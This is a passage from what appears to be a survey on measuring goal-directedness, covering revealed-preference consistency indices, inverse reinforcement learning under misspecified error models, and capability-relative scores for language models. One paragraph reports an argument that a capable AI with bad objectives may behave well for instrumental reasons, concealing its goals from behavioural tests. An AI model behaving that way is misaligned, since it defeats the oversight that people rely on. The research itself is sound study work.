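In the apples and pears example, the inequalities have no solution. The inequality for week 2's basket at week 1's prices is u(2) ≤ u(1) − 5λ(1), which makes week 2's basket worse, but the inequality for week 1's basket at week 2's prices is u(1) ≤ u(2) − 2λ(2), which makes week 1's basket worse. When the inequalities have a solution, the right-hand side also gives the utility function. The utility of any basket is the lowest value of the right-hand side over all purchases t when that basket replaces s. Linear programming can check for a solution, even with a large number of purchases.

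### Three ways to forgive a shopper

Data either satisfy GARP or violate it, so economists have added tolerance in several ways. Afriat's efficiency index, also called the critical cost efficiency index, ignores comparisons between baskets whose costs are close. For a number e between 0 and 1, a purchase reveals a preference over another basket only if that basket would have cost at most e times what the shopper spent. The index is the value of e below which the contradictions disappear. In the apple example, the mixed basket would have cost 80% of the budget in week 2, so that comparison is dropped once e falls below 0.8. The other comparison remains until e falls below 0.5, but dropping one is enough to remove the contradiction, so the index is 0.8.

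Varian's refinement gives each purchase its own e and keeps these values as close to 1 as possible. Here the tester can leave week 1 at 1 and lower only week 2 to 0.8, for an average of 0.9. This shows which purchases make the test fail, but Varian notes that the calculation is much harder. The single index needs only a search that halves the range of possible values at each step.

The Houtman-Maks index measures consistency by dropping purchases instead of shrinking budgets. It is the largest share of purchases that satisfy GARP together. Here it is 0.5, because either week is consistent on its own. According to *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025), calculating the index is NP-hard, so no known method is fast for every large set of purchases.

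The same shopper can get very different scores on different indices. Echenique compares Alice and Bob, who each have two sets of tastes. With one set, they spend 90% of their money on one good, and with the other, they spend 90% on a different good. Over ten periods with the same prices and budgets, Alice follows one set nine times and the other once, while Bob alternates. Echenique calculates that both have an Afriat index of 0.8. Applying the other two definitions to his figures gives the rest of this table.

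| Index | Apple and pear shopper | Alice | Bob |
|---|---|---|---|
| Afriat | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Varian, averaged over purchases | 0.9 | 0.96 | 0.9 |
| Houtman-Maks | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 |

Alice resembles a goal-directed mouse that makes a mistake in one room out of ten, while Bob resembles a system with no settled goal. Afriat's index does not distinguish them because one contradiction lowers it as much as many of the same size. The Houtman-Maks index separates them best, but a contradiction worth a few cents affects it as much as one worth half the budget.

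The same two kinds of tolerance were available for policies. Afriat's and Varian's indices measure the money at stake as a share of spending, so changing the currency does not affect them. The Houtman-Maks index counts choices and does not involve money. *Concave Rationalization with an Ideal Point* (2024) uses it for this reason, in a setting where more is not always better and there is no natural point towards which to shrink a budget. Most environments for AI policies have no budgets to shrink. If seeking cheese is the only admissible goal, allowing two errors in the ten rooms means requiring a Houtman-Maks index of at least 0.8.

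### Checking a test against random choice

A shopper can also satisfy GARP because no violation was possible with her budgets. If her income rises every year and prices stay the same, she can always afford last year's basket, but last year she could not afford this year's, so her purchases can never contradict one another, whatever she buys. Beatty and Crawford (2011) point out in *How Demanding Is the Revealed Preference Approach to Demand?* that a pass may be a triumph for economic theory or may only show that almost any behaviour would pass.

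Bronars (1987), in *The Power of Nonparametric Tests of Preference Maximization*, proposed measuring a test's power with simulated shoppers who choose at random. A computer gives each simulated shopper the same budgets as the real shoppers and picks a random point on each budget line. The test's power is the share of simulated shoppers who fail, so one minus the power is the false-positive rate for this kind of goalless behaviour.

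The two weeks of apples and pears make a very weak test by this standard, so passing it shows almost nothing about a shopper's preferences. A shopper contradicts herself only if she buys less than 6.67 kg of apples in week 1 and less than 6.67 kg of pears in week 2, out of a possible 20 kg each time. Each has a probability of 1/3, so only 1/9 of random shoppers fail. If the economist accepts an Afriat index of 0.9, the share that fails drops from 11% to 7%.

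A test that combines many choices can allow a few errors and still rarely pass random choices, as with the twenty rooms. *Revealing Choice Bracketing* (2020), which tests whether people treat each decision separately, calculates how often random choices pass with zero, one or two errors allowed. For a test based on one pair of decisions, the pass rates are typically 9.1%, 25.6% and 40.5%. When the test combines all the relevant decisions, they are 0.05%, 0.4% and 1.4%. The number of choices needed also depends on how irrational the behaviour is. In the simulations in *A Frequentist Approach to Revealed Preference Analysis* (2022), small to moderate samples were enough to detect large departures from utility maximisation.

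### Selten's score

In 1991, Reinhard Selten proposed a score that combines a theory's pass rate with its permissiveness. *S Equilibrium* (2023) describes it as the share of correct predictions minus the share of all possible outcomes that the theory allows. The score runs from −1 to 1, and Selten derived it from a set of axioms. Beatty and Crawford apply it by subtracting the pass rate of random choosers from that of real shoppers.

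In the ten rooms, with cheese as the only goal, the score is the difference between the two pass rates in the first table. It is 0.348 with no errors allowed, 0.725 with one, 0.875 with two, 0.815 with three and 0.621 with four, so the best tolerance by this measure is two errors.

The best tolerance depends on how often the cheese-seeker slips and on the number of goals. The score peaks at one error for a slip rate of 1% and at three for a slip rate of 20%. With 16 goals, if we keep the same pass rates for the cheese-seeker and subtract the upper limits for random policies, the scores for zero, one and two errors are about 0.33, 0.56 and 0.05, so the best tolerance is one error. In twenty rooms with 16 goals, it is four.

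A theory can fit every subject and still have a low score if it also fits most random choices. *Revealed Preference Analysis Under Limited Attention* (2022) tested theories in which people consider only some of their options. The most permissive theory fitted 96% of simulated subjects who chose at random, so its score could not have exceeded 0.04 even if it had fitted every real subject.

Selten's score gives equal weight to a percentage point of missed cheese-seekers and a percentage point of random policies that pass. This may not suit a tester who expects goal-directed systems to be rare. If only one mouse in a hundred seeks cheese and the rest choose at random, a mouse that passes a test allowing two errors has only a 15% chance of being a cheese-seeker. The chance rises to 41% with one error allowed and 78% with none. The tester may therefore prefer a stricter test than the one with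 the best score, even though it misses more cheese-seekers.

A test's power against random choice is also a poor guide to its power against other kinds of goalless behaviour, such as always turning left. Echenique found a similar problem in testing shoppers. He constructed two sets of prices by relabelling the goods, so that random choosers would do equally well on both. A shopper whose tastes change between purchases has an index of 0.2 on one set and no violations on the other.

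### How 1,182 people scored

*Who Is (More) Rational?* (Choi, Kariv and colleagues, 2014) applied these methods to 1,182 adults from a panel designed to represent the Dutch-speaking population of the Netherlands. In each of 25 online rounds, participants divided points between a blue and a red account along a budget line, which set how many points they had to give up in one account to gain a point in the other. The computer then selected one of the two accounts with equal probability, and only the points in that account counted. Participants received money for one randomly chosen round.

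The budget lines varied at random and crossed often enough to make the test demanding. Choi and colleagues simulated 25,000 people who chose at random, and all of them violated GARP.

| | Real participants | Random choosers |
|---|---|---|
| No violations of GARP | 22.8% | 0% |
| Afriat index above 0.95 | 45.2% | under about 5% |
| Afriat index above 0.925 | more than 50% | about 5% |
| Average Afriat index | 0.881 | 0.659 |

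The strict test has a Selten score of 0.228, since 269 people passed and no random chooser did. Accepting an index above 0.95 raises the number who pass to 534 and the score to at least 0.40. Tolerance improves the test here because, with 25 choices per person, a looser test still rejects most random choosers. On average, each person's largest consistent set contained 22.4 of their 25 choices.

Among 517 households whose main financial decision-maker took part in the experiment, a one-standard-deviation increase in that person's consistency index was also associated with 18% more household wealth, after controlling for income, education, age and other characteristics. Other versions of the analysis gave estimates of 15% to 19%. Choi and colleagues interpret this as evidence that the index reflects an ability to make good decisions outside the experiment. The result is a correlation, but it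 gives the index some support independent of the theory behind it.

The study also shows that allowing too many goals can let poor choices pass. Like the mouse that always turns left, someone who puts every point in the blue account is perfectly consistent with a goal, in this case maximising blue points, and gets an index of 1. Yet the two accounts are equally likely to count, and this person often gives up more red points than they gain in blue ones.

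To catch such cases, Choi and colleagues added a mirror image of each choice, with the two accounts swapped, and recalculated the index. This in effect allows only goals that treat the accounts alike. The average index fell from 0.881 to 0.733.

### Where 0.95 comes from

The 0.95 threshold has no theoretical basis. Varian suggested in 1990 that 5%, the "magic number" of significance tests, was probably a reasonable limit for departures from optimal behaviour, though he thought the answer depended on the problem. He later proposed 0.95 for Afriat's index and admitted his reasons were "sentimental". Cherchye, Demuynck and colleagues (2021), in *Are consumers rational?*, found no consensus among later researchers, who mostly use 0.90, 0.95 or 0.99. In the Dutch study, moving the threshold from 0.95 to 1 would halve the number of people classed as rational.

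Echenique objects that it is hard even to say what a given value means. Researchers often say that a person with an index of 0.8 wastes 20% of their income. The apple and pear shopper could have bought both her baskets at week 2's prices for €18 and saved €2, which is 20% of one week's budget. But she could also have bought each basket in the week when it was cheaper, for €13 in total, and saved 35% of everything she spent. The money pump index measures this 35%. *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?* (2025) explains that the index is based on how much money a trader could extract from a person whose choices contradict one another.

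One reply is to define the index more carefully. *Rationalizability, Cost-Rationalizability, and Afriat's Efficiency Index* (2024), by Polisson and Quah, interprets it as cost efficiency. If the index is 0.8, there is a utility function for which the shopper could never have done better than she did while spending 20% less. Echenique considers this wording accurate and recommends it. Read this way, the index is close in meaning to regret, but there is still no threshold for how much inefficiency is too much.

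Another option is to base the threshold on how random choosers score. An earlier experiment by Choi and other colleagues used 0.90 because most random choosers scored below it. This makes the false-positive rate explicit, but the rate depends on what "random" means. Choosing uniformly along the budget line is only one possibility, and real shoppers who ignored prices might still buy far more bread than caviar.

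Cherchye and colleagues avoid this assumption by using each shopper's own purchases to set the threshold. Their test starts from the hypothesis that the shopper chooses the proportions of goods without regard to the budget, and it works in four steps:

1. Calculate the shopper's Afriat index.
2. Keep the budgets as they are, but shuffle the proportions in which the shopper bought the goods among them.
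3. Calculate the index again for each shuffled record.
4. Reject random behaviour only if the real index is higher than nearly all the shuffled ones.

The test searches for a utility function in every calculation, with the same freedom to choose the goal for the shuffled records as for the real one. It therefore automatically corrects for the extra flexibility of a large class of goals, but it needs a reasonable number of choices. Two weeks of shopping allow only two arrangements, so even the best possible record has a 50% chance of arising at random.

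The same idea works in the ten rooms. Suppose eight pieces are behind left-hand doors and cheese is the only goal. The tester shuffles a mouse's left and right turns among the rooms, keeping the number of each the same, and checks how often the shuffled turns would lead to at least as much cheese as the mouse found.

| Mouse | Cheeses | Shuffled records that do at least as well |
|---|---|---|
| Takes every piece | 10 | 1 of 45 (2%) |
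| Misses two pieces on the left | 8 | 28 of 210 (13%) |
| Misses one piece on each side | 8 | 17 of 45 (38%) |
| Always turns left | 8 | all (100%) |

Unlike a count of errors, this test does not treat the left-turning mouse as seeking cheese. It ranks the four mice in the same order as the agent-and-device comparison does. But at the usual 5% threshold, only the perfect mouse passes, so a tester who wants to allow for mistakes needs a longer walk.

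The 5% is still a convention, but it limits how often a random chooser passes, whatever the budgets or rooms. An index of 0.95, by contrast, can be easy to reach in one experiment and nearly impossible in another.

### Thresholds and graded scores

A threshold suits a tester who has to make a decision or count cases, for example to say what share of a group is close to maximising utility. The tester can calculate its error rates in advance, as in the ten-room table, and adjust the tolerance according to how serious each kind of mistake is. The rates are valid only if the tester fixes the tolerance and the list of goals before seeing the results.

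The drawback of reporting only a pass or a fail is that it hides the exact number of errors, which makes borderline cases look much clearer than they are. With two errors allowed, a cheese-seeker with a 10% slip rate is 17 times as likely to pass as a random mouse, but only 4.4 times as likely to make exactly two errors. The random mouse is about 13 times as likely to fail as the cheese-seeker, but only about twice as likely to make exactly three errors.

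Graded scores keep this information, so they suit comparisons between systems and studies of how goal-directedness relates to other variables. The link with wealth in the Dutch study relies on the whole range of the index. A threshold of 0.95 would have grouped a person who scored 0.94 with one who scored 0.5.

A higher score must then mean more of the property being measured, and Echenique doubts that this holds for Afriat's index. In another of his examples, a shopper switches between two sets of tastes, one for the first two of four goods and one for the last two. As each set of tastes concentrates on a single good, the distance between the shopper's spending patterns grows from 1 to about 1.41. The index rises from 0.42 to 0.5, so the shopper seems more rational as the tastes move further apart. Equal steps in the index can also correspond to very different changes in behaviour, which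 is a problem for any regression that uses it. Echenique recommends reporting several measures and discussing where they disagree.

Graded scores also depend on the environment. An earlier laboratory study of 93 students and staff at Berkeley reported an average Afriat index of 0.954, compared with 0.881 for the Dutch panel. The Berkeley participants faced 50 budgets instead of 25, which gave them more opportunities to contradict themselves, so the raw difference may understate how much more consistent they were. Subtracting the average index of random choosers on the same budgets partly corrects for this and gives a Dutch average of 0.222. *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT* (2023) uses the same correction for a language model.

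## Systematic mistakes and the choice of error model

Two mice walk through the ten rooms repeatedly. One takes the wrong door in rooms 3 and 7 on every walk and the right door everywhere else. The other takes the wrong door in each room 20% of the time. Both find eight pieces on average, so both have a normalised regret of 0.2 and a known-utility MEG of 1.93 nats, however many walks the tester records.

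A second walk is usually enough to distinguish a mouse with fixed errors from one that slips at random. Suppose a mouse missed exactly rooms 3 and 7 on its first walk. If its errors are fixed, it will miss exactly those two again, whereas the probability of this for a mouse that slips at random is 0.8⁸ × 0.2², or about 1 in 149.

But once the tester knows that the errors are the same every time, they may not look like errors. The first mouse behaves exactly like one that wants the cheese in eight rooms and the empty door in the other two. If the tester allows any assignment of rewards to doors, this goal gives it the maximum MEG of 6.93, while the second mouse stays at 1.93. The tester can't learn from more walks through the same rooms whether the first mouse always wants the cheese but errs in two rooms, or has this odd goal and makes no mistakes, because both descriptions predict the same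 choices.

### Planners and rewards

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) argues that this problem is general. The paper describes an agent by a reward function and a planner, a rule that turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all of the agent's rationality and biases. To keep the problem as easy as possible, the paper assumes that the observer already knows the agent's whole policy and its environment.

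Their first premise is that behaviour only constrains the pair. A planner and a reward function fit the agent if the planner turns that reward function into the agent's policy, and for any reward function at all there is a planner that does so. The mouse that misses rooms 3 and 7 fits at least four pairs:

| Planner | Reward function | What the pair implies |
|---|---|---|
| Seeks reward, but errs in rooms 3 and 7 | 1 for each piece of cheese | The mouse wants cheese and has a blind spot |
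| Perfect | 1 for each door the mouse takes | The mouse gets everything it wants |
| Anti-rational: always picks the worst action | −1 for each door the mouse takes | The mouse always gets what it least wants |
| Indifferent: gives the same policy for every reward | 0 everywhere | The mouse wants nothing |

The second premise is that a preference for simple explanations does not rule out the last three pairs. A short program can recover the policy from the shortest pair that fits the agent by applying that pair's planner to its reward function. Other short programs can build each of the last three pairs from the policy, so each is at most a fixed number of bits longer than the shortest pair. Similarly, reversing the sign of a reward function and making the planner pursue the opposite of whatever reward function it receives takes only a few bits, so every pair has a counterpart with the opposite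 reward function and almost the same length.

Specifying two of the ten rooms takes about 5.5 bits. The blind-spot explanation puts those bits in the planner and the perfect-planner explanation puts them in the reward function, so the two totals are about the same.

The argument depends on a programming language in which these operations can be written in little code. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that someone could design a language in which the intended pair has a one-character name, and that nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable. They also show that the result still holds when the complexity measure counts running time.

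A tie is enough to prevent simplicity from picking out the intended pair, but the paper's third premise is that, for humans, the pair most people would find reasonable is *more* complex than the trivial ones. One example is an anchoring effect in which the last digits of people's social security numbers influence how much they are willing to pay for goods. A reasonable pair has to specify how much of each price is preference and how much is anchoring, and why the effect is stronger for chocolate than for wine. The policy alone doesn't contain that division. People also disagree about it. In one study, Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and in another, some participants changed their minds about which choices were rational.

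The paper presents this premise as a conjecture. Disagreement among people is evidence that the division requires extra information, but it does not prove that no short rule could supply that information.

This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to help the agent. Suppose an assistant chooses doors for the mouse without knowing whether it wants cheese or wants to avoid it. If the assistant's policy finds x pieces of cheese, its regret is 10 − x in the first case and x in the second. One of these is always at least 5, half of the worst possible regret. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a theorem by Everitt and colleagues that gives the same bound of one half for any environment when every reward function remains possible.

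An anti-rational planner with a reversed reward makes the same predictions as the original pair in every environment, so a tester who only wants to predict behaviour loses nothing by picking the wrong pair. MEG can therefore give a goal and its opposite equal scores and still work as claimed. But an assistant that used the same result to choose a goal could pick the opposite one and remove all the cheese.

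### What could separate the pairs

Armstrong and Mindermann themselves respond by adding normative assumptions, which cannot be learned from observation, about which rewards are plausible and what counts as roughly rational. They infer that people must share many such assumptions, because people regularly judge one another's preferences and mistakes, and their judgements often agree.

The measures of goal-directedness already contain normative assumptions. The strict test allows only the perfect planner. Orseau and colleagues allow a perfect planner with random slips, and their device model serves as the indifferent planner. MEG allows soft-optimal planners, including ones with negative β that do worse than chance. None of these includes a planner with a blind spot in rooms 3 and 7, so none can represent the first mouse as wanting all the cheese and systematically failing to get it. They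 can only treat its errors as random or attribute a different goal to it.

Researchers can learn the planner from data instead of choosing it by hand. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) report in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that Shah and colleagues tried to learn people's biases from behaviour across similar tasks and found this difficult without prior knowledge. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) uses supervised learning to infer rewards from arbitrarily suboptimal behaviour. Supervised learning needs examples with known rewards, so someone must still make the normative assumption by deciding what the agents in those examples wanted.

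Another reply is to vary the environment, for example by moving the cheese in room 3 to the other door. A mouse that always turns right there would now find the cheese, while a mouse that avoids cheese in room 3 would switch doors. If the mouse still misses the cheese only when the door to it is brightly lit, "avoids bright doors" predicts its behaviour much better than a list of rooms does.

Experiments like this do narrow down the policy. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a 2022 proof that an inferred reward will transfer to new environments if the observed ones differ enough (their transition matrices must be linearly independent), even if the observer can't identify the reward completely. But any such guarantee requires some assumption about the planner. Even a policy specified for every possible environment could come from a perfect planner, an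 anti-rational one or an indifferent one, so more experiments alone can't distinguish a fear of light from a wish for darkness.

Some apparent mistakes also come from gaps in the record. In *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026) point out that a doctor's decision can look wrong in a dataset that omits something the doctor saw. Their method looks for the smallest change to the recorded observations that would make the expert's actions appear optimal. If the experimenter did not record that a cat sat behind the cheese doors in rooms 3 and 7, the experimenter should correct the notes rather than the model of the mouse's planner or goal.

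The third reply is to look inside the system, since different decision procedures can produce the same action but suggest different rewards. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and calls his bet. She may want to win money, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and in this hand the two rewards are exact opposites. If her decision procedure estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls when that chance is above one half, she appears to want the money. If it estimates the chance from Bob's confident manner and calls when that chance is *below* one half, she appears to want Bob to win.

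The strength of this evidence depends on how well the observer interprets the procedure. The observer has to establish that a variable labelled as the chance of winning really represents that, which is harder for a brain or a neural network than for a commented program. The procedure's contents may also not resemble a goal. Rajcic and Søgaard cite research by El-Gaby and colleagues in which mice encoded their progress through a task, a structure that could lead to several different outcomes. However, Arghal and colleagues argue that behavioural success becomes a weaker sign of good objectives as AI systems become more capable, because a system with bad objectives may behave well for instrumental reasons. In that case, no amount of ordinary good behaviour can distinguish such a system from one with good objectives, so internal evidence is worth having even if it is hard to interpret.

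### Which wrong error models do harm

Inverse reinforcement learning has to assume an error model, so researchers have studied what happens when that assumption is wrong. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use two standards for a successful inference. The weaker standard requires the inferred reward to have the same optimal policies as the true one, while the stronger requires it to rank *all* policies in the same order.

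They prove that a model assuming perfect optimality tolerates no misspecification. For example, a mouse that slips 1% of the time will eventually use both doors in every room. An observer who believes the mouse never errs must conclude that the two doors are equally good and that the mouse doesn't care about cheese.

The simple soft-optimal model is far more tolerant. It recovers the right optimal policies whenever the agent's best actions are also its most frequent ones and it sometimes takes every other action. The reason is visible in the ten rooms. Suppose each piece is worth 1 to the mouse, and the observer assumes β = ln 4, which corresponds to a 20% error rate. The model then infers the value of the cheese in a room from how often the mouse misses it there:

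| Actual error rate in the room | Inferred value of the cheese |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.58 |
| 20% | 1 |
| 40% | 0.29 |
| 50% | 0 |
| 60% | −0.29 |
| 100% | Negative, without limit |

When the error rate is below 50%, the model infers that the mouse wants the cheese and so identifies the optimal policy. It can still get the ranking wrong. If the mouse misses the cheese 10% of the time in one room and 40% of the time in two others, the inferred value is 1.58 for the single piece and 0.58 for the other two together, although two pieces are worth more than one. When the error rate is above 50%, the inferred optimal policy is also wrong. The mouse with fixed errors in rooms 3 and 7 falls in the last row for those rooms, so the model infers that it strongly dislikes the cheese there.

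Skalse and Abate show that, under the stronger standard, a wrong β is the only harmless error. The same holds for the causal entropy version of soft-optimality, which MEG uses. The two versions coincide in the ten rooms. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that a wrong β is harmless because changing the level of randomness has the same effect as multiplying the reward by a constant. The paper also considers an expert who is soft-optimal for a slightly wrong reward, in which case the inferred reward transfers to new environments about as well as the expert's own behaviour would. This analysis does not cover deterministic experts, such as the mouse with two fixed errors.

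An error model can also be wrong about how far ahead an agent looks. *Human irrationality* (2021) describes a simulated person in a grid who can see only a few steps ahead and heads for a nearby reward because a larger one is out of sight. An observer who assumes soft-optimal planning concludes that the nearby reward is worth almost as much as the larger one. In tests on random MDPs and a driving task, this wrong model harmed the inference much more than the irrationality itself did. Knowing about a bias lets an observer correct for it instead of treating it as noise and mistaking its effects for preferences.

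### How much a small error matters

Skalse and Abate also prove that none of the standard models is robust to a wrong discount factor or wrong transition probabilities. Their 2024 sequel, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, shows that even small errors of this kind can do serious damage, although in 2022 they had expected the damage to be small. The paper measures the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0, where both rank all policies the same way, to 1. However small the error in either the discount factor or the transition probabilities, there are cases where the inferred reward is at least 0.5 away from the true one, which makes the two nearly unrelated.

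The two-state example shows how this can happen. Suppose that moving from A to B gives a reward of 901, each later step spent in B gives −99, and moving back to A gives −1,000. For a system that starts in A with γ = 0.9, settling in B has a value of 901 − 99 × 9 = 10, shuttling between the two has a value of 5.26, and staying in A has a value of 0. These values are the same as when every step ending in B gives a reward of 1. With γ = 0.91, the value of settling in B is about −100 and that of shuttling is about −52, so staying in A is best.

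An observer who assumes γ = 0.91 and sees the system settle in B would infer that its rewards favour B, when at that discount factor its true rewards favour A. This reversal requires large rewards that almost cancel out. It can't happen here if rewards can depend only on the state where a step ends, because settling in the better state is then optimal at every discount factor. Skalse and Abate note in both papers that restricting which rewards are allowed may remove such cases, provided the true reward is still allowed.

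*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) extends the result on transition probabilities to any policy that an agent derives from the optimal values of its actions. The 2024 sequel similarly shows that no continuous error model, including both soft-optimal ones, can guarantee that a small change in the observed policy leads to a small change in the inferred reward.

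This is less serious than it sounds. With β = 1, a mouse that values each piece of cheese at 0.001 takes the cheese door 50.025% of the time, and one that values each piece at −0.001 takes it 49.975% of the time. An observer would need roughly four million choices to tell them apart. The distance measure ignores the strength of a preference, so mistaking one mouse for the other counts as the largest possible error. An observer would not make this mistake with the 80% mouse.

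Hong and colleagues reach a more hopeful conclusion. They too have a negative result: when actions are continuous, an arbitrarily small bias can cause an enormous error in the inferred reward. But the bias in their proof is adversarial, since it changes the agent's behaviour at exactly the actions in the dataset. They then assume log-concavity, which roughly means that an action that becomes less popular as a reward grows will not become popular again as it grows further. Under this assumption,

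expected squared reward error ≤ (2/c) × average divergence between the true and assumed policies

where c measures how strongly the assumption holds. A better error model then lowers the limit on the inference error.

Their experiments agree with this. In grid worlds where 30% of moves went in the wrong direction, they simulated agents who underestimated that risk or cared too much about nearby rewards. In Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft, they also simulated agents who had not finished learning. The error in the inferred reward rose smoothly with the bias. They then trained a policy to imitate ten human players, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before reaching the pad. As they moved the assumed model from near-optimal play towards this policy, the inferred reward improved steadily.

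The 2024 sequel criticises Hong and colleagues' measure of error because two rewards can be numerically close yet rank policies in opposite orders. It also objects that they assume a single best-fitting reward and don't establish how often log-concavity holds. Their appendix contains a simple navigation task where log-concavity fails.

The two sets of results are compatible because they consider different ranges of reward functions. In the experiments, only one number was unknown, either the value of the goal or the position of the landing pad, so the reward function could not contain large rewards that cancel out. Skalse and Abate allow almost any reward function. A tester with a short list of plausible goals is closer to the situation in the experiments, while one who searches over arbitrary rewards is closer to the one Skalse and Abate study. Neither set of results covers an agent whose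 policy changes while it is being observed. Abdel Sadek and colleagues note that earlier methods for modelling human error, including those that learn it from data, all assume a fixed policy.

### Goals out of reach

Rajcic and Søgaard raise a different kind of objection, that behavioural measures confuse being directed towards a goal with being able to reach it. They give three examples. In the first, a mouse wanders through a grid that contains no cheese. Every strategy is equally good at getting cheese, so random wandering is optimal, and the definition seems to count any agent as goal-directed towards anything it can't influence. In the second, a stone craves cheese but can't move. In the third, a black hole replaces the cheese, and the mouse ends up in it whichever way it goes.

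These examples are sound objections to the strict test, under which every policy is optimal for a utility function that no action can affect. They are also sound objections to Shimi's focus, which can be maximal for bananas in a place without any. They fail as objections to MEG, which is zero for any goal that a system's actions cannot affect. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that MEG is zero for the missing cheese and allow that it may also be zero for the stone. They answer that zero is then the highest score any behaviour could get, so all behaviours are equally goal-directed. All behaviours do score the same, but that score is zero, as MacDermott and colleagues claim.

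Rajcic and Søgaard are less sure about the black hole, because the mouse's moves do affect its path. The formula still gives zero if only the final outcome counts, but the mouse may get a positive score if the utility function also rewards a later arrival, which the mouse can influence. The scores differ because the tester has specified different goals, not because the measure is flawed.

The underlying objection about ability is stronger than the examples, because known-utility MEG does not give a positive score to an agent that tries hard but does no better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard suggest that comparing an agent with its own capabilities could help.

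They also ask how a tester could distinguish goals of different granularity. A mouse may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or only a certain kind. Suppose five rooms contain cheddar and five contain mozzarella. A mouse that takes all ten pieces has a MEG of 6.93 for cheese and 3.47 for cheddar, since only five of its choices affect how much cheddar it gets. A mouse that takes every piece of cheddar and chooses at random in the mozzarella rooms scores 3.47 for cheddar and 1.31 for cheese. The measure ranks the two goals correctly in both cases, but only because the experiment separated them. If every piece were cheddar, both goals would get the same score. Every experiment leaves some distinction untested, so the objection holds against a claim to have found *the* goal, but it has less force against a claim about how well a given goal predicts behaviour.

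In their next example, two mice compete for one piece of cheese. If one moves away from the cheese, the other has to decide whether it is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. A tester can measure either mouse by treating the other's policy as part of the environment, but this requires knowing that policy and assuming that it stays fixed. When the mice keep adapting to each other, the tester needs game theory, and the computation can grow exponentially with the number of possible decisions. This limits current methods, although a quantity can be well defined even when it is impractical to compute.

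### Relative or subjective

Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively. If goals are aids to prediction, as Dennett holds, several different goals may predict a system's behaviour equally well. A goal-directedness score therefore describes how well the system fits a modelling framework, and they think it is a mistake to treat the score as an inner property of the system. They add that people who look for intentional behaviour will find it.

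Much of this is common ground. MacDermott and colleagues describe MEG as the evidence that a chosen set of variables provides, Orseau and colleagues treat systems as agents relative to an observer's alternatives, and Kosoy's scores depend on a reference machine. But a relative quantity need not be a matter of opinion. Speed depends on what the observer measures it against, yet observers who agree on that get the same answer. Similarly, testers who agree on the environment, the goal and the error model will compute the same MEG for the same policy. Testers also don't always find what they look for, since a mouse that picks doors at random scores zero for every goal. The worry is more serious when the tester searches freely, as with the deterministic mouse that found five pieces and scored 1.40 nats for wanting exactly five.

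The choice of error model provides the strongest case against objectivity. Two testers can agree on every fact about the first mouse's behaviour and still disagree about whether it wants the cheese in rooms 3 and 7. Armstrong and Mindermann's argument implies that no amount of further observation of its behaviour is guaranteed to resolve their disagreement.

Rajcic and Søgaard are open to using the measures as practical tools if researchers state their assumptions and keep to suitable settings. They would prefer to simulate many agents in realistic surroundings and watch for features such as persistence, without first defining a goal. Simulations could supply the varied environments that every measure needs, and could reveal dangerous behaviour whether or not anyone calls it goal-directed. But a mouse that persistently avoids the cheese in room 3 may have a goal or a bias, and an observer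 of the simulation would still need an error model to decide which.

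## Separating lack of ability from lack of a goal in language models

A language model that does badly at a task may be unable to do it, or it may have the ability and not use it. Regret and known-utility MEG give the same score in both cases. Researchers can often tell the two apart by running the model many times, giving it parts of the task separately, and reading its internal activations.

Suppose two mice each find eight cheeses on average on a long walk through the ten rooms. When an experimenter tests them in one room at a time, the first picks the cheese door 80% of the time and the second picks it every time. The first mouse therefore does as well on the long walk as its sense of smell allows, while the second has an ability that it doesn't fully use there.

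### Performance relative to ability

In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues turn this comparison into a score. They define goal-directedness as a model's tendency to use the capabilities it has for a goal it has been given:

GD = (actual − random) / (best with the model's abilities − random)

Each term is an expected total reward, and "random" refers to a policy that picks actions uniformly at random. The first mouse scores (8 − 5) / (8 − 5) = 1 and the second scores (8 − 5) / (10 − 5) = 0.6. A score of 0 means random performance, a negative score is worse than random, and a score above 1 means the tester underestimated the model's abilities.

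Like normalised regret, the score stays the same if the tester rescales the rewards or adds a constant to the total. The tester also measures the agent's error model instead of assuming one, by recording its mistakes on small tasks and working out how much they would reduce its reward on a large one.

The score is undefined when ability makes no difference to the result. If AlphaGo would lose every game to AlphaZero even when AlphaGo played its best, the numerator and denominator are both zero. Rajcic and Søgaard suggest that the method could in theory handle their example of a stone that craves cheese, but the stone's score is also 0/0.

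### Measuring blocks and building towers

The experiments took place in a text-based world of three, four or five blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm high. A model could reason freely before choosing an action, such as measuring a block or stacking it on another. Measurements had noise with a standard deviation of 10% of the block's height, and the model could take any number of them.

| Task | What the model has to do | Abilities tested separately |
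|---|---|---|
| Information Gathering | Measure the blocks and build the tallest possible tower from two of them | Estimating a height |
| Cognitive Effort | Divide blocks of known height into two towers, with the lower one as high as possible | Thinking of arrangements, evaluating them, choosing the best |
| Plan and Execute | Choose an arrangement in the same way, then build it | The same three, plus building a given arrangement |
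| Combined | Measure the blocks, choose an arrangement and build it | All five |

In Plan and Execute, each action had a 20% chance of turning into a random one, and each reply from the environment had a 20% chance of including an irrelevant passage from Wikipedia.

For Information Gathering, the researchers predicted a model's best performance in four steps:

1. Ask the model to estimate the height of a single block, and record its errors over many runs.
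2. Take the true block heights from a run of the full task and add a randomly chosen recorded error to each.
3. Pick the two blocks that now look tallest and add up their true heights.
4. Repeat this 10,000 times and take the average.

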